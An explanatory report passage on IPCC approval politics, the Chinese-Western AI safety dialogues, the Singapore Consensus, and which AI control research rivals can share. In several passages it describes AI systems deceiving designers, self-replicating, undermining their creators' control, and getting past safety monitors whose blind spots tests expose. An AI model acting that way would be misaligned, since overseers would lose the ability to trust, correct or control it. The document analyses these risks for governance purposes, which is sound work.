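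Other research suggests that some of the caution comes from the scientists. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists have tended to underestimate coming changes, because their profession values restraint and punishes alarm more than understatement. If so, IPCC reports would still lean towards caution even if governments did not have to approve them.

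Government approval seems to do the most damage when a finding assigns responsibility to particular countries, as in 2014. On physical questions, delegates can rarely challenge authors' data, and the statements have become steadily stronger. In 2021 governments approved a summary calling human influence on warming "unequivocal".

### The InterAcademy Council's review

The IPCC's fourth assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a date that was far too early. The error came from a report that had not been peer reviewed. The claim appeared in a chapter, and delegates do not check chapters line by line. Japan's government questioned the passage during the review, but the authors did not follow up.

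After the mistake became public in early 2010, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, called the assessment process successful overall but recommended many changes. It said that review editors should ensure that authors answered serious comments and that the chair should serve only one term. It called for clearer rules on unpublished sources and a more consistent way of expressing uncertainty. It also found that the IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest.

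The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Authors, review editors, Bureau members and support staff must disclose financial and professional interests that could affect their work. The policy distinguishes an interest from an opinion, so a scientist can hold strong views on climate change and still serve. Oil company employees can also be authors, and some from Saudi Aramco have been.

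The policy does not cover government delegates. This makes sense formally, since their job is to represent an interest, but it means the rules are strictest for the people who write the text and don't apply to the delegates, who can delete it. The IPCC also set up an executive committee, as the review had recommended, but filled it with its own office-holders, without the outsiders the reviewers had wanted to include.

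### The United States leaves

The United States began to disengage from the IPCC a year before it formally withdrew. In February 2025, the State Department sent nobody to the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou. NASA blocked one of its own participants from going and ended funding for a unit that supported authors, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025). The government also missed the year's other session. Before 2025, it had attended every session since 1988.

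On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw the United States from the IPCC and 65 other bodies and treaties, including the UN climate treaty, as soon as possible. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), describes membership of all of them as contrary to American interests.

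American scientists are still taking part because observer organizations, as well as governments, can nominate experts. In March 2025, ten universities and colleges with observer status formed an alliance, hosted by AGU, and submitted more than 280 nominations within weeks. After the withdrawal, the alliance said that over 70 American citizens and US-based experts would keep their IPCC roles, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*. AGU and the alliance have also raised money for travel, which the State Department used to fund.

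The three main volumes have 46 American authors, compared with 210 in the fifth assessment. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* quotes Pamela McElwee, who helped organise the nominations, as saying that the number was about as high as in the previous cycle. Most of the decline therefore came before this cycle, partly because the IPCC recruited more authors from developing and emerging economies, who now make up 51% of the total. Still, no other country has more authors than the United States.

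Katherine Calvin, the American co-chair of the volume on cutting emissions, lost her post as NASA's chief scientist but kept the one at the IPCC. A government can dismiss an official or refuse a travel grant, but it has no formal way to remove someone the IPCC has chosen. Scientists at private universities are safer than those on the federal payroll, but McElwee worried that the government might still try to tell authors what they may do.

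By withdrawing from the IPCC, the United States has given up its say over the wording of summaries, and no university can replace its delegation. The IPCC has also lost a major contributor. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that the panel's Trust Fund was already spending more than it received and, on current trends, will run out by 2028.

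### Six failures to agree on a date

The governments that stayed cannot agree on when to publish the next reports. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second stocktake ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in time for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want a slower schedule (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). They argue that haste would harm the science and leave developing countries too little time to review the drafts.

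In October 2026 the IPCC met in Addis Ababa and failed to set a timetable for the sixth time since January 2024. By then there were four proposals. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the dates:

| Proposal | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
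| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Even the faster proposals would deliver only one volume by then, though ministers would have all three for the closing summit. This slightly weakens the case for rushing, but it doesn't explain why the dispute has lasted nearly three years when the proposals differ by at most ten months for any volume.

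Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas, so observers suspect them of wanting the stocktake to go ahead without an assessment of how to cut emissions. That motive fits Kenya less well. The practical complaint is also partly justified. More than 30 African countries warned that poor internet and electricity supplies would make it hard to join an online session in December, and a delegate from Chad said fewer than ten had managed it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. But the least developed countries, which have the fewest experts to spare for reviewing drafts, want the earlier dates.

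The dispute has also affected the budget. Some countries rejected budget proposals that they said implied a particular timetable, and without an approved budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend the funds it has. On 4 December governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". They again postponed talks on the timetable, to a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the climate science volume, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading".

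Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided by the end of 2026. By his estimate, the countries that wanted later dates have already secured a delay without persuading anyone. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics says that most countries want the earlier dates, but a majority cannot impose them.

### Ownership and delay

Supporters of government approval can point out that a minister who calls a finding foreign propaganda after publication has to explain why the ministry's own delegate agreed to it. Approval also gives a small country with few climate scientists a chance to ask what a sentence means before other countries use it in negotiations. In March, Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, described the IPCC's procedures as a model for other bodies that advise governments on science.

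Ownership binds governments less than this suggests. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. The American withdrawal went further, because a new government disowned decades of findings that earlier administrations had approved.

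Governments have also extended their objections well beyond the summaries. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend the closed sessions, Saudi Arabia and India demanded in March 2026 that the IPCC delete an account of a scientific workshop on climate tipping points from a routine progress report. Saudi Arabia maintained that such a text needed line-by-line approval. Skea left the account in and moved on without the panel's formal acknowledgement. Governments that favour faster reports block decisions too. At the same session, Germany refused to approve the minutes of earlier meetings because they did not name the countries that had spoken.

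Majority voting on budgets and deadlines would remove much of this leverage, and governments could still approve the summaries by consensus. But the IPCC can only change its rules by consensus, so the countries that benefit from delay would have to agree. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's AI panel avoid the problem because governments do not approve their texts, though this also means that no government has committed itself to their findings.

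## Talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists

Scientists don't need a government's approval to publish a joint statement, and Chinese and Western AI researchers have published five since October 2023. They wrote the statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings whose supporters see Pugwash as its model. Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The founders hoped to build a shared understanding of AI's risks and to inform talks between governments, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

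| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Regulation and safety research |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness and verification |
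| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, began as a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI and became independent in 2025. It has never held a dialogue in the United States. Participants meet for a few days, agree on a statement and sign it by name. The organisers publish the statement in English and Chinese but do not publish a record of the discussion.

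People can attend the talks without signing the resulting statement. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, including two of his researchers but not Zhou. Fifteen of the 32 worked for Chinese organisations, compared with four of the 19 signatories at Ditchley.

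### From red lines to cyberattacks

At Ditchley the scientists wanted governments to register every AI model above a certain level of capability and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They also called for red lines, with operators required to immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with every copy. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text, in which they also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

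The Ditchley statement did not specify the red lines. Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly agree to it and take part;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
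- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The other four rules depend on the rule against deception, because safety tests are unreliable if a model can hide what it would do. But the words "unduly" and "substantially" leave the exact limits unclear. To enforce the rules, the scientists proposed an international audit of each country's regulations. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

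The Venice statement, whose recommendations Gardels reproduces in full, set out how such a system might work. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability which suggest that a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm. An international body would make sure that states adopted minimum emergency measures, such as registering models. The scientists also wanted research on how auditors, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips could eventually let one state check what another had declared about its largest training runs.

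In Shanghai the scientists warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They again asked for red lines, this time ones outsiders could verify.

By then developers were close to crossing the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, and may already have crossed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported that its model was misused in 2025 for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. The international audit meant to enforce the red lines did not exist.

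The London statement was mainly about misuse, and mentioned loss of control only as one of several future risks. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the statement predicted that within a year people with very limited means would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. It called for a legal agreement requiring AI systems with dangerous hacking abilities to be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. Beijing and Washington can accept this agenda more easily than the earlier ones, since both fear criminals and terrorists. The statement does not ask either government to limit its own hacking.

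### Singapore as host

Singapore asked scientists for a list of research priorities, a less political task. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries. A planning committee that included Bengio, Russell and Zhang circulated a draft, revised it after several rounds of comments and kept the points on which participants broadly agreed. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). Contributors took part in a personal capacity, and the organisers excluded research on AI policy.

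The Consensus divides the research into three areas:

- Risk assessment asks how likely and how severe a system's harms could be. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Development covers building trustworthy systems. Engineers specify what a system should do, design it and verify that it meets the specification. They also have to check the specification itself, because a system can meet a bad one perfectly.
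- Control, in the Consensus, covers monitoring AI systems after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong. This is narrower than AI control in the broad sense.

The areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it counts as part of the AI system, and to control if it counts as a safeguard added around it.

The second edition was published in July 2026, after a meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. It added society's resilience to AI failures and misuse as a fourth area, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also warned that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may struggle to check whether the supervision works. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt them.

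In 2026, Singapore put employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the same list of contributors as employees of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Few hosts could do this. A small state can because neither China nor the United States regards it as a competitor for leadership in AI. Sweden and Norway played a similar role in the seismologists' expert group.

However, the host government was closely involved. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority supplied four of the seven members of the 2026 secretariat, and one of its officials sat on the steering committee. That gave Singapore far more direct access to the text than Washington or Beijing had. The document's emphasis on safety as a way to speed up AI adoption also suits a trading city, though many of the scientists may well agree with it. Singapore depends on both powers, and Washington's November chip rule covers exports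 to it. It therefore has good reason to avoid subjects that would anger either government, and leaving out policy made that easier.

### Chinese scientists and the state

Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the scientists in Venice. He described them as "disinterested", which is truer of some of them than of others.

Several of the Chinese participants also helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes how the association links existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the government-backed Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China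 abroad, and it does not test models itself. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

The association and the dialogues share people and hosts. The Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute have all co-hosted dialogues. The Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, also co-hosted the association's launch in February 2025. Xue Lan, who has signed three of the statements, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, another signatory, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, who keep research in line with national goals.

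These scientists can still say alarming things in public. Yao told a government-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024 that without action people "are going to be eliminated" by AI. Officials can tolerate such warnings as long as they concern a danger to all of humanity. The Ditchley, Beijing and London statements do not discuss the two countries' military use of AI, state surveillance or controls on chip exports. Scientists from either side may have omitted these subjects to reach agreement or because they feared trouble at home, and outsiders cannot tell which.

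There is no public evidence that the Chinese participants carry written directives like those the Soviet delegates brought to Pugwash. This is weak evidence that they act independently, because historians learned of the Soviet directives from archives decades later. As at Pugwash, official connections also make the Chinese scientists more useful, since officials in Beijing may listen to them.

### Companies, donors and absentees

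The Safe AI Forum accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. It depends on philanthropy. Good Ventures, an American foundation, lists two grants to it totalling about $1.17 million, both recommended by the grant adviser Open Philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists twelve-month grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. A foundation that disliked a statement could decline to renew its grant without ever asking for changes. Donors may have more effect on who is brought together in the first place. Open Philanthropy recommended the money under a programme on the risks of advanced AI, so it was likely to favour people who take those risks seriously.

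Company staff took part in the talks even though company money was kept out. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, signed in Shanghai. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing. The scientists still asked for strict rules on the companies these signatories worked for. The industry had a more formal role in Singapore, because Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sat on the 2026 steering committee.

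Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek signed any of the first four statements. No US federal official signed them or contributed to the Singapore Consensus, but two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry signed in Shanghai. No signatory worked for an institution in Africa, Latin America or India, though India's IT ministry contributed in Singapore in 2026.

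The dialogues also bring together people who already worry about extreme risks. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that he found "remarkable agreement" there. His account is good evidence that nationality did not divide the participants, but it is weak evidence about the views of researchers who think loss of control is unlikely.

### What reached governments

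Officials received some of the statements. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This account comes from the organisers and does not name the officials, and a host can express enthusiasm out of politeness without committing to anything. Participants also met policymakers in Venice and Chinese officials in Shanghai. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, so they at least reached the people who wrote it.

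The best-documented influence of these talks is on Chinese institutions. Singer and colleagues trace the new association partly to a June 2024 conference in Beijing, where Max Tegmark, a signatory of the Ditchley statement, raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The association existed eight months later. But the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of British and American AI safety institutes had also encouraged its founders, and the Chinese government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. By mid-2025 the association had not led to strict safety testing of Chinese frontier models.

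Similar wording is much weaker evidence. The Ditchley scientists wanted rapid shutdown procedures, and a Chinese official quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi called in November for AI to remain under human control. But in 2021, two years before the first dialogue, a Chinese government advisory body chaired by Xue Lan had already written that AI must always be under human control. The scientists may have taken the phrase from Chinese policy, or the same people may have introduced it to both.

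Similar proposals are no easier to trace to one source. The Venice scientists asked for incident reporting in 2024. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes official US-Chinese talks on an incident channel two years later. By then, the two countries had several other unofficial channels. One dialogue on AI and national security had been running for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). In April 2026 an American group travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control, as it describes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*.

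China's leaders also hear such warnings from scientists outside the dialogues. Zheng Nanning, who had signed none of the first four statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That summer he warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

### Whether a signature costs anything

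Critics can fairly say that signatories give up little by signing the statements. When Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing text, he endorsed a call for developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but his signature did not oblige the company to spend anything. Futurism complained that the Venice statement was detailed about remedies but relatively vague about the risks. A more demanding commitment would be for a company to open its accounts to show its safety spending, or for a government to admit foreign auditors.

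Defenders reply that the dialogues are meant to build trust and a shared vocabulary, so that officials have something to work with if they decide to negotiate. The missile-defence talks at Pugwash support this view, because American scientists repeated the same argument for years before Soviet officials accepted it. Such slow effects would hardly be visible after three years. The reply also makes the dialogues hard to judge, because supporters can explain any lack of results by saying it is too early.

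The London statement's wording does not entirely match in English and Chinese. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints the English original beside the official Chinese translation. In the English closing passage, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while in the Chinese the figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

A more important difference is in a footnote on the "non-state actors" whom governments should stop. The English version includes any non-governmental group with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm working under contract for a state would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. The two governments would have to settle that difference before they could agree on which attacks to report to each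 other.

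## Which research on AI control rivals can share

Joint research on AI control, unlike a joint statement, might give either side something it could turn into a product or a weapon, because many control methods also make AI systems more useful. Scientists who want to go beyond statements have to work out which projects they can safely run with colleagues from a rival country, and whether their governments will let them.

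### Safer and more capable at once

In one widely used training method, people rate a model's answers and engineers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI safer, but it also made models much better at following instructions, and so easier to sell. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning it improves performance as a side effect.

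Testing can also help people build dangerous models. To test whether a model could help someone create a dangerous virus, testers need a clear idea of what that help would involve, which would also be useful to anyone trying to build a model that provides it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, therefore suggests favouring techniques that overwhelmingly benefit safety. He argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

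Nobody can measure safety precisely enough to apply this as a formula, but sharing on this basis has a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet bomb without permission. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

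### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues ask what a country risks when its researchers work on AI safety with a rival's. They name four dangers:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the home country.
- It could expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks.
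- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply this list to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | A main risk of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state or company shapes the rules to its own advantage |
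| Infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The methods show how to get more out of a model |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" rates verification and protocols as easier areas for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't advise against trying the latter two. The ranking is based on argument rather than on data about how past projects turned out. It also doesn't consider benefits, so an area could be rated low-risk partly because little depends on it. One of the two lead authors, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, and Bengio is also an author. A security official would probably have rated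 the same areas as riskier.

### Checking a claim about computing power

Suppose two states agree to tell each other about every training run above a certain amount of computation. Each needs a way to check the other's figures. The amount is roughly

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ operations. None of these numbers shows how the model works. Both sides can measure one agreed quantity and nothing else, as in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

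This example largely avoids the first two dangers. Counting operations doesn't teach anyone to build a better model, and the parties can limit the check to facts they have already declared. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Secrets are harder to keep, because an inspector in a data centre may notice which security systems protect it, and engineers who build a measuring device into a chip may need to know the chip's design. Some proposed devices would work independently of the chip they monitor, so their engineers would not need its design. A dishonest partner could also plant a flaw in the verification mechanism and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

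Openness also carries a risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could help people evade it. This worry seems less serious for verification than for tests of dangerous abilities, because a rival would be unlikely to trust a verification mechanism that works only if nobody examines it.

Formal verification is riskier to share than some other verification research, and further from use. Researchers try to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. The proof may uncover properties that nobody knew the system had, which could help one side more than the other. Existing methods are also far from able to handle language models.

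### Protocols and the risk of capture

A protocol mostly records what all parties already know, so drafting one need not reveal much. The incident channel that the United States and China have been discussing would need such a protocol. Lim and Kok report that the proposed channel covers AI incidents that threaten national security, a phrase that still needs to be defined. Developers could also agree on standards for protecting models against theft while keeping their own security measures confidential.

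Of the four areas, protocols look the most exposed to political capture. Whoever drafts a standard decides whose existing practice becomes normal. A government that can't learn secrets from the process can still try to control the wording, as governments do at the IPCC. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international technical standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these rules have given China cover to make foreign companies follow telecommunications standards that Chinese firms had promoted and benefited from. They consider this an exception, and say the most influential standards bodies still work well.

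### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Joint tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks raise all four concerns to some degree. Developers may start to compete for high scores, although measuring an ability does not directly increase it. To find out the most a model can do, testers also look for ways to improve its performance. Researchers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A rival could use newer techniques in the same way, and a hostile developer could use precise scores to check whether its own model was improving. Realistic tests may also require knowledge of a country's real computer systems, and joint exercises may give each side privileged access to the other's models.

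Other evaluations are much safer to share, such as tests for false or biased answers or for a model's behavior in several languages. Rivals could also study why test results in general are unreliable, without working on any dangerous subject.

Sheehan is more willing to take the risk. He thinks ways of testing for dangerous new capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, may be among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange. If the details were too sensitive, officials could discuss their general approach to testing. He also expects some future breakthroughs to come from China, in which case withholding American methods could deprive the United States of Chinese ones.

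Some methods are already spreading without an official exchange. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an analysis that found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests had moved closer to American and British ones and used shared evaluation methods. The second Singapore Consensus lists risk evaluations among its "areas of mutual interest", although Bucknall and colleagues, whom it cites, had been more cautious about them.

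Monitoring systems are central to AI control, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could evaluate them together without the risks of testing the models directly. This seems slightly too optimistic, because a thorough test of a monitor also reveals what it misses, which would help anyone trying to get past it. Scientists could share the test's design and overall results more safely than the specific failures.

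### Verification research in 2026

Much of the newer work concerns verification. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and note that some mechanisms are more mature than others. They also consider how the two countries could develop mechanisms that both would trust. Each country will probably distrust a mechanism that the other designs alone, however well it works.

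Other studies focus on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that hardware mechanisms could provide the technical basis for verifiable agreements if developers build them in time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses chip tracking, inspections and export controls as ways to enforce a limit on computing power. It excludes consumer graphics chips and considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Those problems could easily be harder to solve than the technical ones, since the superpowers could measure nuclear explosions long before they agreed to allow each other's instruments on their territory.

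AI companies want these tools as well. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Their support could bring money and access to chips, but some caution is warranted because an agreed slowdown might preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began.

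*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that collaborative safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans, such as an international agency or a single joint developer, fail. It recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as an important first step, though national rules can make even that difficult.

### How national rules reach a scientist

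American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, so explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the same laboratory. The regulations exempt published information and "fundamental research", which scientists intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Most university work on AI control should qualify. But a researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement to study a company's unreleased model may lose the exemption for that project. The exemption covers only knowledge, so it would not give a Chinese partner access to restricted chips.

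Universities add checks of their own. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidelines under which academics should consider whether others could misuse their results and whether a partner has military links. Academics may also have to check whether a partner is on a sanctions list and whether their subject is on the US Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software.

Research funders can go further than the law requires. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted institutions and their employees. Visas are another obstacle. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reported that Chinese authors submitted the most papers to IJCAI, an international AI conference held in August, but visa problems kept many of them from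 attending.

China has restrictions too. Its Data Security Law of 2021 provides for security reviews before organisations send "important data" abroad, which could affect a joint study of AI incidents. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. State-backed bodies also decide which conferences they fund and which publications help a scientist's career, and in March 2026 they used both powers against the field's most important conference.

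### The NeurIPS dispute

Tens of thousands of researchers normally attend the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool for finding them. Earlier rules had excluded only "Specially Designated Nationals", a US Treasury list often used against militants and drug traffickers. The tool also covered other lists, some of which only stop Americans from buying a company's shares. Taken literally, the new rule would have barred submissions from Huawei and SenseTime.

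Senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage from NeurIPS unless it changed the rule, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, then stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* dates CAST's condemnation to 26 March. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, dates the funding decision to 27 March, shortly before NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologised.

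NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The current, corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, says that American law treats peer review, editing and publishing as services, and that the foundation may not provide them to anyone on the Treasury list. The policy also excludes people whom NeurIPS reasonably believes to be affiliated with a listed party, but accepts institutions that appear only on the other lists. It mistakenly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department.

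The apology did not end the dispute. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still would not count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists. A Chinese researcher who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would seem "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Chinese scientific bodies also asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how they could compete better.

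There is no sign that a US official asked NeurIPS for the broader rule. A cautious reading of the law was enough to threaten the participation of authors from some of China's largest AI companies. The main conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, so people going there don't need an American visa. But the NeurIPS foundation is based in California and has to follow US sanctions wherever it meets. CAST did not forbid anyone to attend, but it withdrew money and professional credit, which made attending risky for people who depended on either.

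CAST's pressure may have worked, since NeurIPS reversed the rule within hours of the funding decision. But other researchers had been protesting for days, and the organisers say the rule was a mistake that they would have had reason to correct anyway. Continuing the boycott after the apology makes more sense as part of an effort to reduce China's dependence on conferences that follow American law than as a defence of excluded authors.

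### What the publication figures show

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. She found that partnership between Chinese and American AI researchers peaked in 2019 and that collaboration networks are separating into a Chinese cluster and an American one, The Wire China reported.

The figures for AI safety are older and somewhat more encouraging. China passed Britain in 2017 to become American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, and it still held that position in the latest complete data that Bucknall and colleagues used, which exclude 2023 and 2024. Most American papers on AI safety had no foreign authors, so collaboration with China was still a small part of the field. The figures end before the disputes of 2026, so they cannot show whether safety research has escaped the wider decline.

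Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers have declined relative to total output even though Chinese scientists are publishing more. Authors based in China led 40% of the roughly 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice the 2020 figure. American researchers therefore have more potential Chinese partners than before.

### Security and its costs

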